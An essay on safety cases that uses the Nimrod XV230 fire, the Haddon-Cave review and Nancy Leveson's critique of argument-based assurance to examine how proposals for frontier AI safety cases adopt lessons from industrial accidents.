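# How frontier AI safety case proposals use lessons from industrial accidents

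## Safety cases and the loss of Nimrod XV230

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given environment. British regulators require one for nuclear sites, offshore oil platforms and military aircraft. Since 2023, academics, AI companies and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have proposed safety cases for frontier AI. The method's best-known failure in the older industries is the safety case for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. Engineers and officials spent four years on it. About eighteen months after they finished, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and all fourteen people on board died. The safety case had identified the hazard that most probably killed them and rated it "Tolerable".

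### What a safety case contains

The UK Ministry of Defence (MOD) defines a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence". The argument must make a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" that a system is safe, and only for "a given application in a given environment". The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* repeats this wording from Defence Standard 00-56 for those who must write safety cases for British military aircraft.

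A safety case needs an argument as well as test reports, because somebody has to explain why the reports support the conclusion. The manual borrows a formula from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at the University of York, that an argument without evidence is unfounded and evidence without an argument is unexplained. The words about application and environment tie the conclusion to stated conditions. If an air force starts to refuel a patrol aircraft in mid-air, the old argument may no longer hold, and someone has to review it.

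The writer of a safety case has to explain what the system is, what could go wrong with it, how bad that could be, what anyone has done about it, and what happens if it goes wrong anyway.

Writers usually set out the answers as a tree. One claim about the whole system stands at the top. Narrower claims below it would together make the top claim true, and the writer keeps dividing until each claim is small enough for evidence to settle. The manual follows one branch of such a tree, about aircrew. Cut down, it looks like this:

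- Top claim: the aircraft is acceptably safe for a stated operation in a stated environment.
  - Sub-claim: the aircraft is safe to operate (its design and upkeep are sound).
  - Sub-claim: crews operate it safely.
    - Sub-claim: the aircrew are competent for the task.
      - They hold the right qualifications. Evidence: course reports, instructors' certificates.
      - They have flown recently enough. Evidence: logbooks, records of monthly logbook checks.
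      - Examiners assess them regularly. Evidence: assessment records, the orders that require assessment.

Each step down the tree needs a reason. The three claims at the bottom establish competence only if it requires nothing beyond qualifications, recent practice and regular assessment. That is disputable, since a crew with all three may still be exhausted. The two common notations show this reasoning separately. Claims Arguments Evidence (CAE) puts an argument between a claim and whatever supports it. Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) calls claims "goals", reasoning "strategies" and evidence "solutions", and has further symbols for context and assumptions. The Military Aviation Authority lets people use any notation, or a whiteboard if they prefer, but it repeats Kelly's warning that elaborate coloured diagrams dazzle readers and make them overconfident.

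A tree can look complete but rest on an unjustified assumption. In the manual's fuller version, one claim holds that standing orders deal with the hazards of flying the aircraft. That claim assumes that somebody has already found all the credible hazards, and the diagram marks this as an assumption for the writer to justify elsewhere. Without that justification, the evidence below the claim may prove very little, even if it is in perfect order. Logbooks are evidence that crews are in practice only as long as supervisors keep checking them, so the manual asks for evidence that includes "verbs as well as nouns", meaning activities that people carry out as well as documents they can produce.

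For the same reason, the manual distinguishes the safety case from the safety case report, which summarises its argument at one moment. A through-life safety case begins at design, and its owner keeps it up to date until the system is retired.

### Where the method came from

The safety case method comes from nuclear licensing. The Nuclear Installations Act 1965 prohibits anyone from installing or operating certain nuclear installations in Britain without a licence, which the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now issues. According to ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities*, a licence condition requires each holder to produce an adequate safety case that includes operating limits.

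Most other British industries at that time followed detailed rules that officials wrote after accidents to prevent them from happening again. These rules lagged behind the technology. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 instead set goals and left operators to show how they met them. This approach suited safety cases well, although the Act did not require them.

On 6 July 1988 an explosion and fires destroyed Piper Alpha, an oil production platform in the North Sea, and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen chaired the public inquiry, and his recommendations led to regulations in 1992 that made safety cases compulsory offshore. Cullen saw the safety case as the way an operator "demonstrates to itself the safety of its activities". He also wanted it to be part of a continuing dialogue with the regulator rather than a one-off exercise. Both ideas put the operator's own understanding ahead of the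 regulator's approval, and the Nimrod safety case fell short in this respect.

Military aircraft came under a similar duty in September 2002. Work on the Nimrod had already begun by then.

### The fire

The Nimrod was developed from the De Havilland Comet, an early jet airliner. XV230 was the first to enter RAF service, in October 1969, and was almost 37 years old when it took off on 2 September 2006 for a surveillance mission over Afghanistan. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* gives the sequence of events. Eleven minutes after the aircraft refuelled in the air, the crew had a fire warning from the bomb bay and a smoke warning from under the floor. Within a minute the fire had broken through the pressure hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, declared an emergency and turned towards Kandahar, but did not reach it.

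Enemy forces nearby cut short the investigation at the crash site. Investigators had photographs and the aircraft's recording equipment, but most of the wreckage later disappeared. A military Board of Inquiry worked out the probable physical causes over seven months. The government then asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate the broader causes, and published his report, *The Nimrod Review*, on 28 October 2009.

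Fuel and heat met in the No. 7 Tank Dry Bay on the aircraft's right-hand side, a compartment that should have contained no loose fuel. The heat came from the cross-feed duct. A brief from the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE) explains that this pipe carried hot air from one engine to another so that crews could shut engines down in flight and restart them. It ran through the bottom of the bay, close to fuel pipes and where fuel could collect. A later addition, the Supplementary Conditioning Pack (SCP), drew hot air from the same duct for air conditioning. The Review's executive summary, which a training company has reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, concludes that this ductwork was without doubt the source of ignition.

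The source of the fuel is less certain. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was most likely. In his account, fuel escaped through a blow-off valve on the No. 1 tank, ahead of the bay, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and re-entered through joints and seals. He thought the next most likely source was a leak from a fuel coupling inside the bay. The Board of Inquiry had rated the two as equally probable, but new evidence led Haddon-Cave to favour the overflow. BAE Systems, the company responsible for the aircraft's design, said the cause "will never finally be determined", in a statement recorded in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*.

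Whether the fuel overflowed or leaked matters for what counts as a hazard. If it overflowed, nothing on the aircraft broke. The valve released fuel and the duct was hot, both as designed, and the combination was deadly. Haddon-Cave was not always careful about this distinction. In *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, a 2013 speech to the oil industry, he spoke of leaking fuel and "a pure technical failure", though he meant to contrast the loss with enemy fire. The dispute changes little for judging the safety case, which was wrong about both ways fuel could end up next to a hot pipe.

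The combination also built up over twenty years. Hawker Siddeley fitted the cross-feed duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added the conditioning pack in about 1979 and permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment in about 1989. Someone had to look at all three together to see the danger, and a safety case for the whole aircraft was the obvious time to do that.

### How the fatal hazard came to be "Tolerable"

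BAE Systems carried out the first two phases of the work, and the Nimrod Integrated Project Team, the MOD group that managed the aircraft, carried out the third. The team was also the customer. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost more than £400,000, according to the Review as cited in Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*.

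The hazard of a fire from the cross-feed and SCP ducts had a number, H73. To judge it, the engineers needed to know how often the duct was hot, how easily fuel could reach it and what would happen if a fire started. The Military Aviation Authority later set the entries in the safety case against the condition of the aircraft:

| Question | Entry in the safety case | Condition of the aircraft |
|---|---|---|
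| When is the duct hot? | Only while engines start | Routinely throughout flight, to supply the air conditioning |
| Can its surface ignite fuel? | Insulation keeps the surface cooler than the air inside | Gaps in the insulation, some bare sections, some in poor condition |
| Do fuel couplings leak? | "Improbable": one leak in a million flying hours | 30 leaks a year in 1988; about one a fortnight by 2006 |
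| Can fuel get in from outside the bay? | No such route identified | Fuel from the blow-off valve had already run back and re-entered on earlier flights |
| What would stop a fire? | A detection and suppression system | Neither detection nor suppression in that zone |

Each of these errors made the aircraft look safer than it was, and they reinforced one another. A reader who believed that the duct was seldom hot and that leaks were rare had little reason to worry about the bay, and a reader who did worry would be wrongly reassured by the fire suppression system listed in the next column. The manual singles out that last entry because a false claim of a strong final barrier discourages people from thinking further about everything that comes before it. In *Zen and safety cases*, a lecture to the nuclear industry, Haddon-Cave (2017) again noted that the fire burned where the crew could not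 reach it and that there was no automatic system to put it out.

Most of the errors needed no deep analysis to correct. Any Nimrod crew could have told the engineers that the duct ran hot in flight, and any maintainer could have told them about the leaks. The route from the blow-off valve was harder to see on paper, although the engineers had service reports to work from. The MOD's guidance describes a technique for finding such routes. ASEMS Online's *Zonal Hazard Analysis* defines it as a study of where things sit in a system, including unrelated systems that happen to be close together. An engineer who examines the fuel system and the hot-air system separately, each by its function, can pass both without noticing that fuel can drip from one towards the other.

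The failure that followed was more one of management than of engineering. BAE Systems did not finish assessing H73. Its reports listed the hazard as "Open", meaning that work was outstanding, and "Unclassified", meaning that it had no risk category. The reports left 40% of all hazards open and 30% unclassified, many with only a note that further work was required. At handover meetings in 2004, the company gave its customer the impression that the task was complete. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately kept quiet about how many hazards were still open or unclassified.

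Neither the project team nor QinetiQ noticed. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ sent an inadequately briefed representative to the critical meeting, and later signed off the work without reading any of BAE's reports. The project team then categorised the outstanding hazards itself, rating H73 "Tolerable". According to Army Technology, Group Captain George Baber, who led the team, later told the inquest that it had graded an explosion in the dry bay as "improbable", and that a higher grade would have triggered further action.

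In November 2004, four months before work on the safety case ended, the SCP duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. Haddon-Cave thought this should have been a "wake up call".

He concludes that with proper skill and care the engineers would have found the fire risk, the MOD would have dealt with it, and XV230 would not have been lost. The claim about the engineers is convincing, since the facts were available on the aircraft and in its records. The claim about the MOD assumes that a ministry short of money would have grounded or modified an aircraft it badly needed. With an honest rating for H73, though, someone would at least have had to make that decision knowingly.

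### Why the work went wrong

Haddon-Cave's central explanation is that almost everyone involved believed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for thirty years. The safety case therefore became a paperwork and tick-box exercise. People showed confirmation bias, looking for material that supported the conclusion they already held.

Thirty years of flying gave the belief some support, but it was poor evidence about this hazard because the permanent refuelling equipment was only about half that age, the aircraft's parts were wearing out and its missions had changed. A record of safe flights is evidence about the aircraft as it was then and the conditions it flew in, which is why a safety case is tied to a stated environment.

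The belief also affected the daily work. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* cites Haddon-Cave's description of the Nimrod safety case as an "archaeological" exercise, in which people dug up decades-old design documents and did little new analysis. He called the general result "paper safety", meaning work that produces documents without finding or reducing hazards.

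Independent advice should have guarded against this, but QinetiQ never clarified its role. The project team also failed to appoint a proper independent safety adviser to audit the work, although its own safety plan required one. The MOD "outsourced its thinking", in Haddon-Cave's phrase, and did not act as what engineers call an intelligent customer, a buyer that knows enough to question what its contractor delivers.

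He saw a longer history of cuts and reorganisation behind these failures, and gave it a chapter, *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*. After a 1998 defence review, the MOD cut its budget by 3% over three years and assumed further efficiency savings of 3% a year. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which supported aircraft in service, had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. The MOD abolished the post of Chief Engineer RAF and the Inspectorate of Flight Safety. It also removed a tier of senior officers from the chain that delegated responsibility for airworthiness; Baber said losing the tier above him left him feeling "abandoned". The wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased demand for Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept the old ones flying. A former senior RAF officer told the Review that by 2004 getting ahead depended on being "on top of your budget"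 rather than on airworthiness, as it once had.

In July 1998 a team reviewing the Nimrod's airworthiness warned of low staffing, declining experience and a conflict between shrinking resources and growing demands. Notes of a meeting that September describe the team's report as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

Haddon-Cave called these pressures a significant causal factor in the loss and said they partly explained the failures of individuals but did not excuse them. His evidence is mostly interviews and the timing of events. Cuts at the MOD explain well why the project team was distracted and signed documents it had not read. They explain much less well why BAE Systems left hazards open and hid this, which he blamed on poor planning, rushed work and the company's ethical culture.

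### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave listed twelve shortcomings that he considered common to safety cases in general, not just the Nimrod's. They were too long and obscurely written, and they gave trivial hazards the same attention as catastrophic ones. Safety cases for older aircraft relied on searches through historical paperwork and ignored the effects of age. MOD teams routinely handed the writing to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft, and operators and maintainers had little say. The cost was out of proportion to the risk. Safety cases were written to show compliance, and auditors checked the process rather than the substance. Once complete, they went unused; the Nimrod safety case was fully accessible only from one computer terminal at a BAE site, and crews at RAF Kinloss did not know it existed. He also called safety cases self-fulfilling prophecies, because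 their writers set out to argue that a platform was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe.

Kelly had made several of these criticisms in a 2008 article, "Are Safety Cases Working?", which Haddon-Cave wanted to be compulsory reading. One trap Kelly describes is the "apologetic" safety case, which engineers write after the design is final, when they can only make excuses for it. Another is an imbalance of skills, where an industry trains people to build safety cases but hardly anyone to criticise them.

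His remedy was to keep the exercise and change its character. The MOD should bring the work back in-house and rename the safety case a "risk case", a document that sets out how a system could cause harm. It should also follow six principles, which Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* lists under their acronym, SHAPED. Most of them answer particular complaints:

- Succinct, against bureaucratic length.
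- Home-grown, against outsourcing and the absence of operators.
- Accessible, against documents that nobody on the front line could open.
- Proportionate, against cost and effort that bore no relation to the risk.
- Easy to understand, against obscure language.
- Document-lite, against volumes of paper.

These principles cover who writes the document and how it reads, but not what the argument has to contain. The complaint about self-fulfilling prophecies is the one most concerned with the reasoning itself. Of the measures listed, only the new name addresses it directly, by prompting writers to start from the danger. A team could follow all six principles and still produce a document that was wrong about the duct.

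Other recommendations address that weakness through changes outside the safety case itself. Haddon-Cave proposed four principles for military airworthiness as a whole: leadership, independence, people and simplicity. He wanted an independent airworthiness authority, and a safety culture in which people report problems and question assumptions. In *Nimrod Review*, a December 2009 statement, Haddon-Cave welcomed the MOD's acceptance of 80 of his 84 recommendations, including the new authority, named duty holders with personal responsibility for risk and a new approach to safety cases. The new regulator still uses the term "safety case" rather than "risk case", but its manual keeps much of the substance. The manual requires operators and maintainers to take part, and it deliberately omits a template that people could fill in without thinking.

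Paper safety has persisted. In June 2026 the nuclear regulator, ONR, replaced two of its guides on safety cases with a single shorter one. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) describes the aim as a return to practical documents that operators use, rather than ones they produce mainly to satisfy the regulator. Haddon-Cave made a similar complaint seventeen years earlier, and the nuclear industry is where safety cases began. Some critics go further than he did. Sujan et al. (2016), who compared safety cases across industries, cite Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, among those who found little evidence that safety cases work as a regulatory tool.

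The newest candidates for safety cases are frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which can write software, do research and carry out long tasks on their own. Proposed safety cases for them mostly rely on four types of argument. An inability argument is that the model lacks the capability to cause the harm in question. A control argument is that safeguards around the model would prevent the harm even if the model tried to cause it. A trustworthiness argument is that the model would not cause the harm even if it could, because it reliably behaves as its developers intend. A deference argument is that other AI systems judge the model to be safe, and people have good reason to believe them.

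## Leveson's objections to safety cases, and the replies

Haddon-Cave wanted the MOD to write better safety cases, but Nancy Leveson, who published her criticism two years after his report, doubted that regulators should rely on them at all. *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2011) uses "safety case" only for an argument that a system is safe, and "assurance case" for the wider family of documents. In February 2014, in a mailing-list discussion headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, she narrowed her criticism further to safety cases under goal-based regulation, where the regulator sets a goal and the developer argues that the system meets it. She excluded the final report in which a company records how it followed a regulator's rules.

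Leveson argues that regulators should not certify a system on the strength of an argument for its safety. She reasons that people who have to show that a system is safe look for evidence that it is, and that reviewers cannot easily see what the writers left out. She adds that a persuasive argument is not a hazard analysis, which is a search for the ways a system could cause harm, and that there is little evidence that safety cases reduce accidents.

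### Writers who look for support

In *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems*, a set of lecture slides from about 2011, Leveson holds that someone can always argue that a system is safe, and produce evidence for it, whether or not it is. Even honest people who set out to prove safety notice the evidence that helps and interpret the rest in its favour. For example, an engineer who has to support the claim that fuel couplings rarely leak will look for a reliability figure and move on after finding one, whereas working out how fuel could get into the bay would sooner or later lead the engineer to talk to the mechanics who deal with the leaks.

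A contributor to *Safety Cases*, another discussion on the same mailing list, turned this into a question about evidence, asking whether the activity that produced it would have revealed the problem if the system lacked the property it needs. A test that a dangerous system would also pass gives a safety claim almost no support. Hobbs (2015) was more pessimistic, writing in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* that researchers had shown that it is extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, to produce a safety case free of confirmation bias.

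Ladkin (2014), in *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, doubted that confirmation bias has any special connection with safety cases. He had worked closely with six to twelve professional assessors, most of them under safety case regimes, and saw no difference between their approach and that of assessors in civil aerospace. He also had not seen the bias systematically affect how people with some training judge arguments. A safety case author in the same discussion added that a writer can claim only what the evidence supports.

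Neither reply fully answers the objection. Ladkin's experience is with assessors, who start work after the writer has chosen the evidence. A claim can fit that evidence even if the writer left out unfavourable service reports. Ladkin is probably right that the bias occurs under every regime, since an engineer using a checklist also prefers to find that each item is met. But a safety case writer is assigned to argue that the system is safe, which is a reason to expect more bias. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2021) count confirmation bias among the credible criticisms. They work at the University of York, where Kelly and others did much of the founding research on safety arguments, so they had no obvious motive to concede the point.

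### What a reviewer cannot see

A reviewer can check whether a claim follows from its evidence, but if the writer has missed a hazard, there is no claim about it to check. A careful reviewer of the Nimrod safety case could have asked to see the fire suppression system and found that it did not exist. The same reviewer would have had to know the aircraft well enough to think of the missing route from the blow-off valve independently.

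Whether a written argument helps or hinders here is disputed. One participant in the 2014 discussion summarized the points at issue in another message, headed *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*. One point was that an explicit argument may increase confirmation bias and so make good review harder, presumably because the reviewer follows the writer's path through the evidence. The participant called this a real scientific disagreement. Kelly (2011), in *Introduction to Safety Cases*, took the opposite view that when the argument stays implicit, nobody can easily judge whether it is complete. Kelly also pointed out that developers know more about their systems than regulators do, which makes it even harder for a regulator to find a gap from test reports alone.

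Leveson's objections and the replies could both be right, but about different gaps. Writing the argument down exposes a missing step between a claim and its evidence, such as an aircrew competence claim that omits fatigue. It is much less useful for finding a hazard that nobody included in the argument tree.

The defenders' main answer is that a strong reviewer should challenge the safety case. Wilkinson made this argument in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, a section-by-section reply written in December 2011 and revised in 2014. He had spent the 1990s as a British offshore regulator and helped develop the safety case regime after Piper Alpha, so he was defending his own work, but he also knew how it operated. He accepted Leveson's point about confirmation bias. He wrote that this bias was why the British and Australian offshore regimes put so much emphasis on rigorous challenge by the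 regulator, which he thought her paper neglected.

The method's success therefore depends on the regulator. *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?* (2018) lists this dependence among the published criticisms and attributes the criticism to Steinzor (2011). The mailing-list summary also included the point that safety cases increase the need for strong adversarial review. The participant who wrote it held that all safety assurance needs strong review, and understood Leveson to mean that strict rules reduce the effort this review takes. The Nimrod project lacked such review because its independent adviser signed off reports it had not read.

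### Why an argument is not a hazard analysis

A safety case covers only the hazards that somebody has found. If the search for hazards was poor, the system can still kill people even when every step of the argument is valid. Leveson thinks the usual search methods are weak at finding the hazards behind a whole class of accidents.

Engineers use most of these methods to look for failures. In fault tree analysis, for example, an engineer starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of broken parts and mistakes that could produce it. But some accidents happen when every part does what its designers intended. Software can meet its specification and still be dangerous because the specification was wrong. If Haddon-Cave was right about the overflow, the Nimrod fire was an accident of this kind. In *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, Leveson (2026) still complains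 that most of the tools are 50 to 70 years old and that the assumptions behind them about what causes accidents are no longer complete.

Her remedy is to reverse the task. Engineers should set out to show how the system could be unsafe, and change the design when they succeed. The method she developed for this is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which finds hazards by examining how people, organisations and technology control one another. Leveson, in *STPA Handbook*, explains that it covers unsafe interactions between working parts as well as failures of parts, and that a team can begin it while the system is still a concept. Dobbe (2022), in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, gives the definitions from her book. The analysis goes roughly as follows:

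1. The analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. Leveson's definition of a hazard is narrower than the everyday one: a state of the system that will lead to an accident under worst-case conditions around it.
2. They draw the control structure, which shows who or what gives instructions to whom, and what information comes back.
3. They ask how each control action could be unsafe. Someone may take a wrong action, fail to take a necessary one, take it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or continue it too long.
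4. They turn the answers into constraints on behaviour, and look for scenarios in which the system would break them. A common cause is that the controller has a false picture of what it controls.

On the Nimrod, the hazard would be fuel in the same bay as a hot duct. Supplying hot air would be an unsafe action whenever fuel may be present, and the constraint would be to keep the two apart through the aircraft's design or operation. The analysis would identify scenarios in which the crew had no way of knowing that fuel had entered the bay, and engineers believed the duct was hot only while engines started. The same questions apply to the organisations involved. The project team controlled BAE Systems by accepting or rejecting its work, but received a false picture of that work at the 2004 handover meetings. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* extends STPA to organisations, with a case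 study of how the drug Vioxx came to market and was later withdrawn.

This reconstruction has the benefit of hindsight. A diagram of who controls what does not show that fuel from a valve can run along the fuselage and back in through a seal, so someone would still have needed to know the aircraft or inspect it. STPA helps analysts ask better questions, but analysts using it can still miss a hazard.

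Leveson's slides offer some evidence that the questions are better. Analysts used STPA to look for ways an American missile defence system could launch by accident. They found so many that deployment and testing stopped for six months, and in many of the scenarios every component was working as intended. In a joint project with the Japanese space agency, researchers compared STPA with fault tree analysis on an unmanned cargo spacecraft. They found some causes with both methods and others only with STPA. These results come from the method's inventor and measure hazards found rather than accidents prevented. Still, a hazard analysis is meant to find hazards, and the delay to the missile system suggests that people outside the analysis took the results seriously.

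A team can include STPA results in a safety case, so this objection applies mainly to teams that write an argument instead of doing an analysis. Leveson also insists that engineers must build safety into a system and cannot add it afterwards through certification. Habli and colleagues reject as a false premise the idea that companies only ever produce safety cases at the end of development. But the guide *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) warns that practitioners sometimes leave the work until the end, when it can no longer influence the design. It links this delay to confirmation bias, because there is more pressure to show that a system is safe once it is finished. The description that Habli and colleagues reject therefore does fit some real safety cases, including the Nimrod's.

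### Rules instead of arguments

Other engineers shared Leveson's doubts about safety cases but wanted a different replacement. In *Software Certification* (2011), Wassyng, Maibaum and colleagues asked whether there is a case against safety cases. According to Habli and colleagues, Wassyng's group thought companies would do better to put their effort into following detailed, prescriptive standards written for their own field, with stronger inspection.

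*The Recent Trend to Assurance Cases Pros and Cons*, a set of slides from the same group, presents civil engineering as the model and uses concrete as an example. The standard for concrete sets requirements for the product and prescribes how engineers must analyse it. It rests on theory that experiments have confirmed, and an inspector can check compliance by measuring. Engineers in such fields use established methods, and committees update the rules often. In a safety case, by contrast, the developer chooses the argument, and the reviewer has to judge whether it is good.

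*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) groups Langari and Maibaum (2013) with Leveson and Wassyng as critics who think safety cases give false assurance because an adequate one is very difficult to write or to review effectively. Kelly, a defender of the method, made part of this point in 2008, when he complained that industry trained people to build safety cases but hardly anyone to criticise them.

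Wilkinson replied that detailed rules need a settled technology. Leveson had compared offshore oil with the US Navy's nuclear submarines. Wilkinson thought this a poor comparison, since one organisation runs a few classes of submarine, while many companies run offshore installations of very different designs. He wrote that rulemaking could never have kept up with the changes in offshore technology. He also pointed out that a rulebook relies on a safety argument too, that whoever follows the rules will be safe, and that this argument is no easier to prove than a safety case's.

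Most people on both sides accept some mixture of prescriptive rules and safety cases. Lord Cullen recommended both after Piper Alpha. Kelly (2014), in *Software Certification*, observed that experts disagree about software standards, but he also criticised safety case authors who ignore the experience those standards contain, and thought it sensible to use standards and safety cases together. Habli and colleagues reproduce an MOD diagram, the McDermid Square, that suggests how to balance the two: the less familiar the problem and its solution, the more argument, evidence and independent scrutiny a project needs.

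This advice is reasonable, but where engineers have no proven rules and most need an argument, they also know least about what a good argument must contain. A bridge inspector who doubts a calculation can compare it with thousands of bridges, while the reviewer of a wholly new kind of system has little to compare it with and is more likely to accept whatever sounds convincing.

### Whether safety cases reduce accidents

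Leveson states in her slides that there is "almost no evidence" that argument-based safety cases are effective, and that most of the published ones she had seen were incorrect. In the 2011 paper, she wrote that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, had experienced "much higher accident rates". Wilkinson objected that she gave no source for this and that published North Sea data did not support it. He was right to ask for a source, but the data he cited started in the late 1990s, several years after the safety case regime began, so they cannot show what the regime changed.

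Better data would be hard to get because major accidents are rare and regulators tend to introduce safety cases alongside other reforms. Counts of ordinary workplace injuries are no substitute, because they do not track the risk of a disaster.

The existing evidence on safety cases is mostly opinion. Wilkinson quotes a 2003 literature review by the consultancy Vectra on the perceived benefits and disadvantages of the British regime. It found good support for the view that the regulations improved how companies identify and control hazards. Some organisations had never thought about their operations in such a structured way before preparing a safety case. Views on safety culture were mixed, and some companies questioned whether the benefits justified the cost.

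In a 2017 report for NASA, Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill made the fullest attempt to find out what it means for assurance cases to "work". They collected seven claims from the literature and interviews with experts, including that assurance cases are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone, allocate responsibility better and offer a more efficient path to certification. Buhl and colleagues cite the report for the finding that practitioners mostly consider safety cases effective. MITRE (2025), an American research organisation, also draws on it in a presentation about assurance methods.

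That finding deserves some weight because practitioners see things that outsiders do not, including hazards that somebody fixed because the safety case drew attention to them. But it is weak evidence. Habli and colleagues note that the report relies entirely on existing literature and on what people said about their own work, and that the seven claims are too broad to test easily. People who have spent years on safety cases also have reasons to believe in them, and such belief can be misplaced, as it was when almost everyone who worked on the Nimrod safety case believed the aircraft was safe.

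Habli and colleagues conclude that the evidence for the value of safety cases is weak, but that does not mean they have no value. Researchers have not properly evaluated most other safety activities either, including Leveson's own remedy and Wassyng's standards, so missing evidence cannot by itself favour one over another. The useful comparison is between safety cases and whatever else a company would do with the money and the engineers' time. The MIT Energy Initiative's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* uses "Paperwork Culture" for the bad outcome that Haddon-Cave called paper safety.

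The York researchers sketch a study comparing aircraft software projects that used either a safety case in GSN, a detailed log of hazards, or the documents that an existing aviation standard requires. The study would first assess how well each project's engineers understood the hazards, and then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. The researchers suspect that a rigorous argument would make little difference for a familiar braking system but more for an unmanned aircraft that taxis by itself. They admit that the study would be expensive and that industry might not pay for it.

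Without such studies, both sides argue about the Nimrod. Leveson claims in her slides that the investigation placed "primary responsibility" for the accident on the use of safety cases. This overstates the finding, since Haddon-Cave blamed the organisations that did the safety case work badly and wanted the MOD to keep safety cases in another form. Wilkinson replied that the Nimrod safety case was seriously flawed and that Leveson relied on it too heavily.

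Blaming bad workmanship is a fair reply for one accident, but if every failure is explained that way, no accident could ever count against the method. Haddon-Cave thought that the Nimrod's faults were common in other safety cases too. A method that works only when exceptional people apply it is a poor basis for regulation, so it matters how often ordinary organisations, with deadlines and budgets, do the work badly, and nobody seems to have counted. The Nimrod accident can't show whether safety cases help on average, but it does show in detail how one went wrong, and several of that safety case's faults match weaknesses that Leveson, Kelly and even the method's defenders describe in general terms.

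### Five lessons for a new safety case

Anyone who proposes safety cases for a new technology can use these weaknesses as a checklist:

- **Omitted hazards.** An argument covers only the hazards that somebody has found. The search for them needs its own method and its own justification.
- **Confirmation bias.** Writers who have to show safety find support for it. Someone needs the task of showing how the system could be unsafe, and the evidence should include tests that a dangerous system would fail.
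- **Weak independent review.** A safety case depends on reviewers who know the system, have time to read the evidence and can refuse approval.
- **Arguments written after the design.** Once the system is finished, the safety case can no longer change it cheaply, and the pressure to approve it is at its highest.
- **Causes in organisations and whole systems.** Accidents can come from budgets, contracts and poor communication, or from parts that all work as intended. An argument about the technical product alone will miss them.

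## Which AI proposals cite accidents, and for what purpose

Six documents on safety cases for frontier AI, published between 2024 and 2026, differ widely in what they take from older industries. Three cite the Nimrod Review, but only one of those mentions the aircraft outside its reference list. The other three name no accident, although they recommend some of what Haddon-Cave and Leveson wanted.

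### Three degrees of adoption

A proposal can adopt a lesson from an accident to three different degrees. A citation mentions the lesson but leaves the proposal unchanged. A process change alters who does what, and when. A structural change alters the claims and evidence that the safety argument must contain.

QinetiQ failed to read the reports it approved, and a safety case proposal can use that lesson in different ways. A proposal that only repeats that reviewers must read what they approve is citing the accident. One that gives reviewers two months with the evidence and the power to refuse approval changes the review process. The proposal changes the structure of the safety case if the case must also claim that the review was adequate and support this with a record of what the reviewers read, tested and rejected, because a developer without such a record could not complete the argument.

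A structural change is harder to ignore than a process change, since anyone who reads the argument can see when it is missing. But structural changes are not always more useful. If QinetiQ had read BAE's reports, someone might have noticed that hazard H73 was still open, though the argument for the Nimrod would have kept the same form.

### What the authors cite

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) is the earliest of these documents and the only one that discusses the Nimrod in its text. It introduced the four types of argument (inability, control, trustworthiness and deference) that most later proposals use. Clymer and colleagues cite Leveson's 2011 paper for the point that safety arguments often leave out important threats and that reviewers may not notice, and Haddon-Cave for a similar concern about the Nimrod. They conclude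 that regulators should review a "risk case" written by outside experts alongside the developer's safety case. This changes the process by adding a second team and a second document, but leaves the developer's own argument as it was.

Clymer and colleagues also cite a 2020 article by Leveson on software to argue that passing tests is necessary but does not prove safety, and that a manufacturer cannot judge the reliability of every car on the road from the few it has stress-tested. This point bears on the structure of their framework, in which a developer who argues that a model is trustworthy must show both that it behaved well in tests and that it will continue to do so for as long as it is in use. They explain the need for the second claim mainly through problems in machine learning, such as dangerous inputs too rare to turn up in testing. Leveson's article supports the claim by comparison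 and was probably not its origin.

Buhl and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, cite the Nimrod Review once, alongside Leveson's paper, a paper by Andrew Hopkins of the Australian National University, and the NASA report on whether assurance cases work. They use these sources to support what they call a core lesson from other industries, which is that errors and confirmation bias can seriously affect safety cases without a capable review body. Their recommendations therefore concern the review process. They want reviewers to have expertise in frontier AI, time to study a safety case in depth, powers to gather information, and access to the model. They add that a regulator may have to pay unusually high salaries to attract such people, and that decision-makers should be wary of relying on safety cases too much until the reviewers are ready.

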